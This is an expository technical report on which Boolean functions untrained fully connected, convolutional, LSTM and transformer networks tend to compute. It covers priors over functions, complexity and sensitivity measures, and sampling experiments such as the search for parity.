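# Which Boolean Functions Untrained Convolutional, Recurrent and Transformer Networks Compute

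## Boolean functions, random networks and measures of simplicity

An untrained neural network with random weights computes a random function, and some functions appear far more often than others. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied this in small fully connected networks, where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The functions that appeared often were simple. The upper limit on a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, a pattern called exponential simplicity bias.

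This pattern may help explain why networks usually predict well on new data, even though they often have many more weights than training examples and could simply memorize the examples. If most settings of the weights give simple functions, a network that fits the data will probably fit it with a simple function. But most networks in practical use are not fully connected. Convolutional networks, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and transformers connect their units in other ways, and each architecture has its own probability distribution over functions. Functions of a few bits are useful for comparing these architectures because a computer can evaluate a network on every possible input and record exactly which function it computes.

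### Functions and the prior over them

A Boolean function takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1. Its truth table lists the outputs for all 2^n inputs in numerical order, so the table is a string of 2^n bits. For two bits, the inputs are ordered 00, 01, 10, 11, so AND has the truth table 0001, and exclusive or, which returns 1 when the two bits differ, has 0110. Each entry can be 0 or 1 independently, so there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits. That gives 16 functions for two bits, 256 for three, about 4.3 billion for five, and 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, for seven, the number of bits used in much of the experimental work.

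A network with a single output unit computes a Boolean function once a threshold turns its output into a bit, say 1 if the output is positive and 0 otherwise. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the mapping from weight settings to the resulting functions the parameter-function map. Many settings give the same function, since a small change to the weights usually changes no output bit. Given a probability distribution over the weights, the prior P(f) is the probability that a network with weights drawn from that distribution computes the function f. Equivalently, P(f) is the share of weight space, measured by that distribution, in which the network computes f.

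The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose someone drew random networks until one agreed with every example in a training set. The chance of ending with a particular function f would be zero if f contradicted an example, and otherwise proportional to P(f), as *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) explains. Real training adjusts weights step by step, and how closely it resembles this procedure is an empirical question.

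If all Boolean functions of seven bits were equally likely, each would have probability 2^-128. Even the perceptron, the simplest network, gives a distribution over functions that is far from uniform. It multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds the results and returns 1 if the sum is positive. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved that if the weights of a perceptron with n input bits come from a distribution symmetric about zero in each coordinate, the number of inputs on which it returns 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

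The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs second. All 2^n patterns of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different count of ones. For example, take two bits and let the first weight be larger in size than the second. With both signs positive, the perceptron returns 1 on three inputs. With only the first positive it returns 1 on two (10 and 11), with only the second positive on one (01), and with both negative on none.

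For a perceptron with seven input bits, every count of ones from 0 to 127 has probability 1/128. Only the constant 0 function has no ones, so its probability is 1/128. The perceptron can produce seven functions with exactly one 1, and their probabilities add up to 1/128. The probabilities of the functions with 64 ones also add up to 1/128, but there are very many of these functions. So a function whose outputs are mostly 0s or mostly 1s has, on average, a much higher probability than a balanced one.

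### Ways to measure simplicity

The most general measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. No algorithm can compute it, so experiments rely on substitutes.

Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity measures how well a truth table compresses. It is computed by cutting the table's string from left to right into words, each the shortest stretch that has not appeared before. Valle Pérez and colleagues average the word counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiply by the base-2 logarithm of its length. For the two constant strings, they use the logarithm alone. A seven-bit function has a truth table with 128 entries, so a constant function scores 7. The function that returns the last bit has the alternating table 0101…, which splits into three words (0, 1 and a copy of what came before) and scores 21.

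The score depends on the order in which the table lists the inputs, even though that order is not a property of the function. The function that returns the second-to-last bit gives 00110011…, which splits into four words and scores 28, though it differs from the previous example only in which bit it returns. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the effect negligible for simple orderings such as the numerical one.

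Another substitute is the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function. In practice, researchers use the "sum of products" form, an OR of several ANDs, and count the operations left after running a standard minimization algorithm. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of bits, and Bhattamishra and colleagues could do it only for inputs of up to 10 bits.

The entropy of the truth table is a much cruder measure because it depends only on the fraction p of entries that are ones. It equals −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p), which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a function with equally many zeros and ones. The alternating table 0101… and a patternless 128-entry table with 64 ones therefore both have entropy 1.

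Sensitivity instead measures how the output responds to small changes in the input. The sensitivity of f at an input x is the number of single-bit flips of x that change the output. Averaging over all 2^n inputs gives the average sensitivity, which lies between 0 and n. Dividing this by n gives the normalized form, which is the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output. Average sensitivity can be estimated from a sample of inputs, so it can be used on strings far too long for a full truth table.

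Because functions with different sensitivity profiles can have the same average sensitivity, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) use the whole profile in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. The profile gives the number of inputs with each sensitivity from 0 to n.

A k-sparse function, or k-junta, depends on at most k of the n input bits. Flipping any other bit doesn't change the output, so the function's sensitivity is at most k at every input. For n = 7, there are 21 ways to choose two bits and 16 functions of those two bits, so at most 336 of the 2^128 functions are 2-sparse. The converse, that functions with low sensitivity are sparse, holds only approximately.

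#### The Fourier expansion

Sensitivity also has an algebraic form. Write the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1, for inputs and outputs alike. The product of the bits in a set S is then +1 if an even number of them were ones and −1 otherwise, so the product is the parity of the bits in S. Every Boolean function is a weighted sum of these parities, in exactly one way. This sum is its Fourier expansion. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give the majority of three bits as an example:

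MAJ(x1, x2, x3) = ½x1 + ½x2 + ½x3 − ½x1x2x3

The coefficient of a parity is 1 minus twice the fraction of inputs on which the function and the parity differ. For any Boolean function the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so one can think of them as weights spread over the sets S. O'Donnell (2021) shows that the average sensitivity is the average size of S under these weights:

average sensitivity = sum over all S of |S| × (coefficient of S)²

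For three-bit majority, the three single bits contribute 3 × 1 × ¼ and the triple contributes 3 × ¼, for a total of 1.5. Direct counting gives the same value, because six of the eight inputs have sensitivity 2 and the other two have sensitivity 0, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. Low average sensitivity means that most of the weight is on parities of few bits.

### Seven bits, worked through

To show how the measures differ, the table gives their values for five functions of seven bits and the values to expect for a function picked uniformly from all 2^128.

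| Function | Entropy | Average sensitivity | Normalized | Sensitivity profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | all 128 inputs at 0 |
| AND of all seven bits | 0.07 | 14/128 = 0.11 | 0.02 | 120 at 0, 7 at 1, 1 at 7 |
| Dictator | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | all 128 at 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 280/128 = 2.19 | 0.31 | 58 at 0, 70 at 4 |
| Parity | 1 | 7 | 1 | all 128 at 7 |
| Uniformly random | near 1 | 3.5 expected | 0.5 | 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7, 1 expected at 0 to 7 |

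A dictator function returns one of its input bits and ignores the rest. Flipping that bit is the only single-bit change that alters the output, so every input has sensitivity exactly 1. This report repeatedly uses the dictator function FIRST, which returns the first bit.

Majority returns 1 when there are more ones than zeros. On seven bits, a single flip can change the output only when the bits split four to three. There are 35 inputs with four ones and 35 with three, and flipping any of the four bits in the majority changes the output. That makes 70 × 4 = 280 sensitive pairs of input and bit, and dividing by the 128 possible inputs gives an average sensitivity of 2.19. Majority has the highest average sensitivity of any monotone function, meaning one whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when an input bit rises from 0 to 1. O'Donnell and Tan show that for large n its average sensitivity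 grows like the square root of 2n/π.

For a uniformly random function of seven bits, each of an input's seven neighbours has the opposite output with probability ½, so the expected average sensitivity is 3.5. Individual functions stay close to that value, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. A network whose functions typically have an average sensitivity of 1 or 2 is therefore far from sampling functions uniformly.

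The dictator and majority functions show why the profile is useful. The dictator is simpler by average sensitivity, but majority has 58 inputs with sensitivity 0, where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged, and the dictator has none. Which of them a random network is more likely to compute may depend on whether the architecture favours functions with low average sensitivity or functions with many inputs of sensitivity 0.

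The measures give very different results for parity, which returns 1 when the number of ones is even. One short sentence describes it, and its truth table follows a short rule: start with 1 and repeatedly append a copy of the string with every bit flipped, giving 10, 1001, 10010110 and so on. If exclusive or counts as a basic operation, six operations and a negation compute parity on seven bits. In sum-of-products form, however, parity is as complex as a function can be. No two inputs with output 1 are neighbours, so no terms merge, and the expression needs 64 products of seven bits each. Parity also has maximum entropy and sensitivity.

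The claim that random networks are biased towards simple functions is therefore indefinite until someone fixes a measure of simplicity in advance. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the general point that any predictor corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, and so has a simplicity bias relative to that choice. A bias towards low sensitivity is a different finding from a bias towards short programs, although the difference is smaller for most functions that networks produce than it is for parity. Bhattamishra and colleagues computed sensitivity, expression size and entropy for 200,000 random transformers and LSTMs on seven bits and found that the measures were significantly correlated. This correlation does not remove the difference for parity, which is one of the functions people most want to know about.

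### The fully connected baseline

The experiment that set the pattern for this field used a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each, and one output. ReLUs pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the weights from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths, recorded each network's truth table and counted how often each table appeared. Their largest sample had 10^10 networks.

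The counts spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample could resolve. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed 1/(r ln N), where N = 2^128 is the number of functions. This curve, which has no adjustable parameters, gives the most common function a probability of about 1 percent and implies a range of 39 orders of magnitude between the most and least likely functions. Most of that range is extrapolation, since a sample of 10^10 networks cannot resolve probabilities much below 10^-10. A function that appears only once gets an estimated probability of one over the sample size, but its true probability may be far lower, so the researchers left such functions out of their plots.

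They then plotted probability against LZ complexity, using a sample of 10^8 networks. Every function with high probability had low complexity. Simple functions with low probability are compatible with this pattern, which concerns only the ceiling. The ceiling fell roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which matches the bound

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity estimate, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f.

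The bound comes from algorithmic information theory. Anyone who knows the architecture and the weight distribution could in principle compute P(f) for every function f and build a code that gives frequent functions short codewords, with about log2(1/P(f)) bits for f. The codeword together with a description of the network determines f, so the Kolmogorov complexity of f is at most log2(1/P(f)) plus a constant for describing the network. Rearranging gives the bound with a = 1. The constant is small because the instructions for building a network and running it on all inputs are short. The argument is no longer a proof when a computable measure such as LZ complexity replaces Kolmogorov complexity, and researchers estimate a and b for each network.

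The bound limits the probability of complex functions, but it does not prove that any given architecture is biased. A network that computed all 2^128 functions with equal probability would also satisfy it, because no 128-bit truth table needs a description much longer than 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that if there is a bias, it will follow the bound. Mingard and colleagues add that the predicted probability depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so the bound may miss differences between architectures that come from how they are wired. Finding those differences requires measurements, or theorems about particular architectures like the one for the perceptron.

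The even case can occur. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) examines seven-bit networks whose units apply tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and +1. When the weights have a moderate spread, the prior is very close to that of ReLU networks. As the spread grows, the networks enter a "chaotic" regime, in which successive layers push similar inputs further apart, and the prior moves away from the curve above. At eight times the standard spread, the prior is still biased quite strongly towards simple functions. In the fully chaotic limit, the bias disappears and every function is equally likely.

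Depth has a milder effect. Valle Pérez and colleagues found more complex functions when they increased the number of hidden layers from zero to two, probably because the larger networks can express more. Between two and eight layers, the distribution shifted back towards simple functions.

### From a bit string to one bit in three architectures

A convolutional network slides small filters along the string. Each filter multiplies a few neighbouring bits by its weights, adds the products and applies a ReLU, using the same weights at every position. Later layers do the same to the previous layer's outputs. Without pooling, a final layer gives each position its own weights and sums everything into one number, whose sign is the output bit. With pooling, the network first averages each filter's values over all positions, or takes the largest, and then forms the weighted sum. Pooling discards most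 of the information about where in the string a pattern occurred. If the filters also wrap around from the end of the string to the beginning, rotating the string cannot change the output. Such a network cannot compute FIRST, and at seven bits it can compute at most 2^20 of the 2^128 functions.

An LSTM processes the string one bit at a time, carrying a memory vector and a hidden vector from step to step. At each step it combines the current bit with the hidden vector to produce a vector of candidate values and three sets of "gates", which are numbers between 0 and 1. One set of gates scales down the old memory, another scales the candidates before the network adds them to the memory, and the last controls how much of the memory passes into the new hidden vector. The weights are the same at every step. After the final bit, a weighted sum of the hidden vector gives the output. An LSTM can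 compute parity naturally by flipping one stored value whenever it reads a 1.

A transformer encoder handles all positions at once. It first gives each position a vector for its bit plus a vector for its place in the string, and it appends one extra symbol at the end or adds a special classification symbol. For each position, every layer computes a score for every other position, and softmax, an exponential formula, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer then takes the weighted average of the other positions' vectors, a step called attention. A small fully connected network processes this average, the layer adds the result to the position's previous vector, and layer normalization rescales the sum to a standard mean and spread. The output bit comes from a weighted sum of the entries of the final vector at the extra symbol. In an average over n positions, a single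 bit tends to have a weight of about 1/n, which suggests why flipping one bit might matter less here than in an LSTM.

### Drawing the weights

An architecture's prior depends on the distribution chosen for its weights, and the studies of LSTMs and transformers use several. Bhattamishra and colleagues use four. The uniform scheme draws every weight and bias from the interval between −10 and 10, and the Gaussian scheme draws each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The other two are versions of Xavier (or Glorot) initialization, a standard way to set starting weights before training. The normal version uses a standard deviation of 1/√d in a layer with d units, so the spread shrinks as the layer gets wider. The uniform version replaces the normal distribution with a uniform distribution over an interval. The vectors that represent symbols and positions keep a standard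 deviation of 1.

These schemes produce weights of very different sizes. With 256 units per layer, Xavier normal weights have a standard deviation of 1/16, and the Gaussian scheme's standard deviation is 160 times as large. In a ReLU network without bias terms this would make no difference, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor never changes the sign of the output. In an LSTM, large weights push the gates close to 0 or 1. In a transformer, attention scores are dot products of two vectors that each scale with the weights, so weights 160 times as large give scores about 25,600 times as large for the same inputs, and softmax then puts nearly all the attention on a single position. A result about random transformers under one scheme therefore may not hold under another. The uniform and Gaussian schemes sample weight space broadly, while Xavier initialization is closer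 to where training begins.

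## Counting the functions that sampled networks compute

The most direct way to measure an architecture's prior is to draw many random networks and count the functions they compute. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for small fully connected networks, and their procedure works equally well for an LSTM or a transformer. One draws random weights, runs the network on all 2^n inputs to get its truth table, and repeats with new weights. The share of networks whose truth table matches a function f estimates its prior probability, P(f).

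### What a sample can resolve

Direct sampling works only for very short input strings, because each additional bit doubles the number of runs per network and squares the number of possible functions. Computing one network's truth table takes 32 runs with five bits, 128 with seven and over a million with 20. With 20 bits, almost every table in the sample would also appear only once.

The estimated probability of a function that appears c times has a relative standard error of about 1/√c, so an error of 10 percent requires about 100 appearances. In a sample of 10^8 networks, only functions with a probability of at least one in a million are expected to appear that often. If fully connected networks follow the rank curve 1/(r ln N) from the previous section, about 11,000 of the 2^128 functions are that common. The same curve implies that functions with a probability above 10^-8 account for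 only about 16 percent of the total probability. Roughly five draws in six therefore give a function too rare for the sample to measure, and a plot of P(f) against complexity shows the most common functions but leaves out most of the probability.

Any repeated function in a sample of seven-bit functions is strong evidence that the prior is uneven. If all seven-bit functions were equally likely, even 10^10 draws would have less than one chance in 10^18 of producing any function twice. With five bits, ten million uniform draws would produce about 11,600 matching pairs, so a five-bit function's count has to be compared with the uniform probability of 2^-32.

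A count of zero in N draws still sets an upper limit on a function's probability p. The chance that none of N independent networks computes the function is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN), which falls to 5 percent when pN is about 3. The 95 percent upper limit on p is therefore about 3/N.

### The search for parity

Bhattamishra and colleagues used direct sampling to look for parity on five-bit strings. They drew 10 million LSTMs with two layers and a hidden size of 8, using the uniform scheme. About one in 30,000 computed parity, or roughly 330 networks, a count with a standard error of about 5 percent. They also drew 10 million transformers, none of which computed parity.

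A uniform choice among the 2^32 functions would give parity once in 4,294,967,296 draws. LSTMs compute parity about once in 30,000 draws, which is about 143,000 times as often. If the LSTM count also included the complement of parity, which returns 1 when the number of ones is odd, the uniform chance doubles and the ratio falls to about 71,600. Bhattamishra and colleagues give a ratio of over 60,000, having rounded the uniform chance to less than one in two billion.

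None of the 10 million sampled transformers computed parity, which gives an upper limit of about 3 in 10 million on their rate. That limit is at least 110 times below the LSTM rate, so random transformers compute parity far less often than random LSTMs do. But it is also nearly 1,300 times above the uniform chance of 2.3 in 10 billion. Transformers might compute parity hundreds of times more often than a uniform choice would and still give no example in a sample of this size, so the search doesn't show that they compute it less often than a uniform choice would. Pushing the upper limit below the uniform chance would take about 13 billion transformers with none computing parity, slightly more than the 10^10 fully connected networks in the largest sample of Valle Pérez and colleagues.

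Parity's gain over a uniform choice also reveals little about its rank among the functions that LSTMs compute, because a strongly uneven prior raises many functions far above 2^-32. Any five-bit function that appears even once per 10 million networks is about 430 times more likely than under a uniform choice. Still, probabilities add up to 1, so at most 30,000 functions can be at least as likely as parity. This puts parity in the top 0.001 percent of the 4.3 billion functions, even though it has the highest possible sensitivity.

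### Why recurrent networks compute parity

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its current state and the new symbol determine its next state. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that automata are a common formal model of recurrent networks, and that parity needs only two states. The automaton for parity starts in the state "even" and switches state only when it reads a 1.

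An LSTM uses the same weights at every step, so it can compute parity on five bits by repeating one rule, without having to get all 32 outputs right separately. It's enough for its hidden vectors to fall into two groups, where reading a 0 keeps the vector in its group and reading a 1 moves it to the other. The same rule computes parity on longer strings as long as the groups stay separate.

Parity is common among two-state automata. Each combination of state and bit can lead to either state, which gives 16 transition tables. The outputs of the two states can be chosen in four ways, so there are 64 automata with a fixed starting state. Two of them compute parity on five-bit strings, one by changing state on every 1 and the other by changing state on every 0. A random two-state automaton therefore computes parity once in 32 draws, compared with once in 4.3 billion for a random truth table.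 A random LSTM computes parity much less often than the automaton, once in 30,000 draws. But the large weights of the uniform scheme push its gates close to 0 or 1, which probably makes it behave more like a machine with a few distinct states.

This account predicts that the LSTMs' gain grows rapidly with string length. The one-step rule stays the same as strings get longer, but the probability of drawing parity uniformly at random from all Boolean functions falls from 2^-32 at five bits to 2^-128 at seven. The search covered only five-bit strings, so it did not test this prediction.

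The account also suggests that an LSTM should rarely compute sparse parities, which depend on only a few of the input bits. To return the parity of only the second and fourth bits, for example, an automaton has to track its position as well as the parity so far, which takes eight states in a straightforward design. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that sparse parities need more states than full parity, but are easier than full parity for Boolean circuits, which others have used as a model of transformers. An architecture's prior can thus favour functions that are short to describe in terms of its own operations, which differ between LSTMs and transformers.

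Bhattamishra and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the transformer results. The attention weights of random transformers showed that these networks behave much like "hard-attention" transformers, in which each attention step reads a single position. Earlier work had shown that hard-attention transformers can compute only functions in the class AC0, which circuits of AND and OR gates can compute with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of gates. Parity is outside this class, but the class describes what happens as strings grow long. At five bits, an OR of 16 ANDs computes parity, so membership of AC0 can't by itself explain why none of the 10 million transformers computed it.

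### Other measures of complexity at seven bits

Bhattamishra and colleagues used 200,000 random seven-bit transformers and LSTMs to correlate measures of complexity, which allows a broader comparison than parity alone. They drew the weights with the uniform scheme and gave the networks 1, 2, 4 or 8 layers and widths from 8 to 768, with equal numbers of each combination. They computed sensitivity, entropy, expression size and the critical sample ratio, which on Boolean inputs is the fraction of inputs for which flipping at least one of the bits on its own changes the output.

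The table lists three of these measures for familiar functions of seven bits. The last column gives the number of ANDs in the smallest sum-of-products expression.

| Function | Normalized sensitivity | Critical sample ratio | ANDs (products) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of all seven bits | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Dictator | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0.31 | 0.55 | 35 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 64 |

The critical sample ratio gives the dictator and parity functions the same score because it doesn't distinguish an input with one sensitive bit from an input with seven. Expression size does distinguish the two functions, since it is 64 times as large for parity as for dictator. It is also far larger for majority than for dictator.

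Some of the correlation between the measures follows from their definitions. Normalized sensitivity can't exceed the critical sample ratio. It also can't exceed twice the share of the rarer output, because every sensitive pair of neighbours includes one input with that output, and each such input has only n neighbours. A function with a normalized sensitivity of 0.5 must therefore give the rarer output on at least a quarter of its inputs, so its entropy is at least 0.81. High entropy doesn't imply high sensitivity, since the dictator function has an entropy of 1 but low sensitivity.

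The simplicity bias is therefore more than a bias toward low entropy. Mingard and colleagues sampled perceptrons with seven input bits and compared functions with the same number of ones in their truth tables, and hence the same entropy. Among these functions, LZ complexity still set an upper limit on a function's probability. Functions with 64 ones have higher entropy than functions with 47, but the most likely of them were more probable than the most likely functions with 47, because a table with 64 ones can be as regular as 0101…. Among functions with the same number of ones, the bias toward simplicity was weaker when weights were drawn from a uniform distribution than from a Gaussian.

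To compare expression size, Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled another 50,000 networks, using four-layer transformers and one-layer LSTMs, both of width 64. They conclude that random transformers are more strongly biased towards low-complexity functions than LSTMs are. This result and the parity search agree with their sensitivity measurements, which the next section covers.

These experiments measure how complex the functions of random networks are as a group, but not P(f) for individual functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted P(f) against expression size, entropy and the critical sample ratio, but they used fully connected networks. The two kinds of result can look very different, as they do for networks with tanh units.

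### How tanh networks lose the bias

The probability that a random network computes some function of complexity K depends on how many such functions there are and how likely each one is. The number of functions grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^-K, the two factors cancel and all complexities are about equally common. If instead every function is equally likely, nearly all networks compute complex ones.

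Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured both quantities for fully connected tanh networks with seven input bits, ten layers and 40 units per layer. They sampled 10^8 networks at each of several weight standard deviations from 1 to 8. At a standard deviation of 1, the distribution over complexity was nearly flat, as it was for ReLU networks. At 8, most of the sampled networks computed complex functions.

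Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimate that when the weights had a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function. The average probability is 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-39, so the simplest functions had probabilities near 3 × 10^-14, too low for them to appear in 10^8 draws. At a standard deviation of 1, where the prior resembles that of ReLU networks, the most common function had a probability of about 1 percent, according to the rank curve. Increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 8 therefore made the simplest functions more than 10^11 times rarer. The same increase made almost no difference for ReLU networks.

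A sample can consist almost entirely of complex functions even when the prior strongly favours simple ones, because there are so many more complex functions. For the same reason, even a small share of simple functions implies a very large bias towards them. If 1 percent of a sample of seven-bit networks computed 2-sparse functions, of which there are at most 336, the average probability of these functions would be about 3 × 10^-5, or 10^34 times their probability under a uniform distribution. This average wouldn't show whether probability falls exponentially with complexity. Testing that requires estimates for individual functions, or at least for groups at several levels of complexity.

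LSTMs apply tanh to their candidate values and to their memory, so the result for tanh networks suggests that an LSTM's prior may depend more on the size of the weights than a ReLU network's does.

### Components that make random networks simple

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, studied which components of a network produce a bias towards simple functions. Most of their experiments used fully connected networks with two real inputs and one real output. They evaluated each random network on a grid of 64 by 64 points and treated the result as a grayscale image. They measured the image's complexity by how much high-frequency variation it contained, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and by LZ compression. The three measures were closely correlated.

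With ReLU units, almost all the random networks produced smooth, simple images, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Similar units, such as GELU, which replaces ReLU's sharp corner with a smooth bend, also produced simple images, but these became slightly more complex with depth and large weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with both. The same contrast between ReLU and tanh appears in the seven-bit counts, although the inputs here are continuous and the measure is different.

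Teney and colleagues then added other components to these networks:

- **Residual connections**, which add a layer's input to its output, brought complexity down to some of the lowest levels for all types of unit, regardless of depth. They let the signal bypass the nonlinear steps that would otherwise pile up.
- **Layer normalization**, placed before each unit's nonlinearity, removed almost all of the effect of weight size. Multiplying the weights by a constant multiplies the values that enter the normalization, which then divides the constant out again.
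- **Multiplicative interactions**, in which the network multiplies one set of internal values by another, made the functions more complex as depth and weight size grew, even with ReLU units.

Width had no effect.

The researchers also built a network with no preference for low frequencies, whose weights directly set the strengths and phases of a fixed collection of sine waves. With random weights, it produced images that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it to fit its training points perfectly, but its predictions elsewhere were essentially random. Therefore, not every trainable network is biased towards simple functions.

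In a transformer, residual connections and layer normalization should lower complexity, while attention should raise it because it multiplies internal values together. Normalization doesn't fully remove the effect of large weights, because the network multiplies the normalized vectors by further weight matrices to compute attention scores.

Teney and colleagues tested transformers using untrained copies of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. For each sequence, they drew new weights from GPT-2's usual starting distribution, supplied one random token and let the model add the most probable token at each step until it had produced 100 tokens. They averaged the LZ complexity of 1,000 sequences for each version of the model.

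The standard version produced relatively simple sequences. If each token had been drawn uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, most sequences of 100 tokens would contain no repeats. Replacing GELU with ReLU lowered the complexity, and replacing it with tanh or sine raised it. Increasing the scaling factor in layer normalization, which makes the internal values larger, generally raised complexity. Gaussian units gave low complexity at small scaling factors but overtook most of the others as the factor increased. Greater depth magnified the differences between the versions.

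The ordering of the units thus carries over from small fully connected networks to a transformer. The evidence on normalization and residual connections is less direct. Teney and colleagues changed the scale of layer normalization in GPT-2, but they added and removed these two components only in the fully connected networks, so the claim that they keep random transformers simple is an inference from those experiments.

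### Bit strings from untrained language models

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) had earlier come closer to measuring a prior in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They had untrained GPT-2 models write ten-bit strings, using two tokens to stand for 0 and 1 and drawing new random weights for each string. They generated a million strings. Only 1,024 different strings are possible, so each would appear about 977 times under a uniform choice. That is enough to estimate the probabilities of ordinary strings well, which is impossible for seven-bit Boolean functions.

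Goldblum and colleagues defined the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. The constant string 0000000000 has complexity 1, and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Only 52 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings have a complexity of 5 or less. They found that random GPT-2 models of three sizes gave exponentially higher probability to strings of low complexity. The models could also predict the next bit of a low-complexity string better than chance.

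The effect was much weaker in strings of 100 bits. Goldblum and colleagues compared 100,000 strings from each model with 100,000 uniformly random ones:

| Source of the strings | Mean complexity, untrained | Mean complexity, trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |
| Uniform choice | 98.36 | n/a |

With samples this large, the gap between the average complexity of 98.00 for strings from untrained models and 98.36 for uniformly random strings is far too big to be due to chance, but it is tiny compared with the effect of training. The complexity of a 100-bit string is 100 minus the length of the longest stretch that appears at both its beginning and its end. If that stretch is 01, for example, the complexity is 98, because repeating the first 98 bits reproduces the string. This overlap averages 1.64 bits in uniformly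 random strings and averaged about 2.00 in the strings from untrained models. The typical 100-bit string from a random GPT-2 is therefore hardly more repetitive than a series of coin flips.

The mean barely reflects rare strings, however. If one model in a thousand produced a constant string and all the others produced uniformly random ones, the mean would fall by only about 0.1, yet constant strings would be more than 10^26 times as common as under a uniform choice.

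The experiment also measures a prior over strings rather than over Boolean functions. A language model generates its string one bit at a time, and each bit depends on the earlier ones, so a tendency to repeat is enough to make the string simple. The entries of a truth table come from separate runs on different inputs, and no run has access to another's output. A strong preference for repetitive strings therefore doesn't establish an equally strong preference for simple truth tables.

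### The exponential law outside fully connected networks

A literature search found no plot of P(f) against LZ complexity for convolutional networks, LSTMs or transformers on Boolean inputs. All existing plots for Boolean functions come from fully connected networks, including perceptrons. In the most recent sampling study the search found, Kövér and colleagues drew random transformers under four weight distributions but reported their sensitivity profiles instead.

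Valle Pérez and colleagues list the conditions under which the bound from algorithmic information theory should describe a system well. The rule that turns weights into functions must be simple and nonlinear, and there must be many functions and many more weight settings than functions. The rule must also not produce mainly outputs that only look random, like the digits of π, because a compression measure would wrongly rate them as complex. A standard convolutional network, LSTM or transformer appears to meet these conditions as well as a fully connected network does, which is a reason to expect the law to hold for them too. But the bound only sets a maximum probability for each function, and the tanh networks show that the bias toward simple functions can weaken greatly without any change to the wiring.

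The closest direct test on another architecture used images. Valle Pérez and colleagues used random four-layer convolutional networks to sort 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into two classes. There are 2^1000 possible labellings, too many to estimate their probabilities by counting repeats, so they used an approximation based on very wide networks. The estimated probability of a labelling correlated closely with the network's critical sample ratio on the same pictures, a measure of complexity, and simpler labellings were more likely. This supports a simplicity bias in convolutional networks, but only on a small sample of natural images, not on a complete truth table.

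For Boolean functions, the exponential law has direct support only in fully connected networks. In LSTMs, the probability of only one function, parity, has been measured, and for transformers there is only an upper limit on that probability. Complexity distributions at seven bits show that LSTMs and transformers differ, but not how P(f) falls as complexity rises in either. Random transformers do show an exponential pattern in ten-bit output strings. No comparable counts were found for convolutional networks on Boolean inputs.

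The missing measurements look feasible. Sampling 10^8 networks on seven-bit strings takes 12.8 billion runs, 40 times as many as the search for parity among 10 million LSTMs. A convolutional network with pooling and filters that wrap around would be an especially good case because it can compute at most 2^20 seven-bit functions. If all of them were equally likely, each would appear about 95 times in 10^8 draws. If their probabilities instead followed the same kind of rank curve as those of fully connected networks, even the rarest should appear several times. Direct sampling could then measure almost the whole prior, not just its most common functions.

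## Measured sensitivity of random LSTMs and transformers

When strings are too long for researchers to count functions, they can still estimate sensitivity by drawing random strings, flipping each bit in turn and recording how often the output changes. This gives one number per network, and researchers can compare the distribution of these numbers between architectures. Here "sensitivity" means the normalized average, which runs from 0 to 1, unless a number of bits is given.

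Bhattamishra and colleagues made this comparison for LSTMs and encoder transformers, mostly on 20-bit strings but also on other lengths from 5 to 200 bits. For each combination of settings, they drew between 75 and 1,000 networks, depending on the computation required. For strings longer than 10 bits, they estimated each network's sensitivity from 10,000 random strings.

That many strings is enough to keep the standard error of a network's estimated sensitivity at or below 0.005. At 20 bits, the estimate takes 210,000 runs per network, a fifth of the number needed for the full truth table. The number of networks is a bigger limitation. If 4 percent of random networks computed some unusual kind of function, a sample of 75 would have about a 1 in 20 chance of containing none of them.

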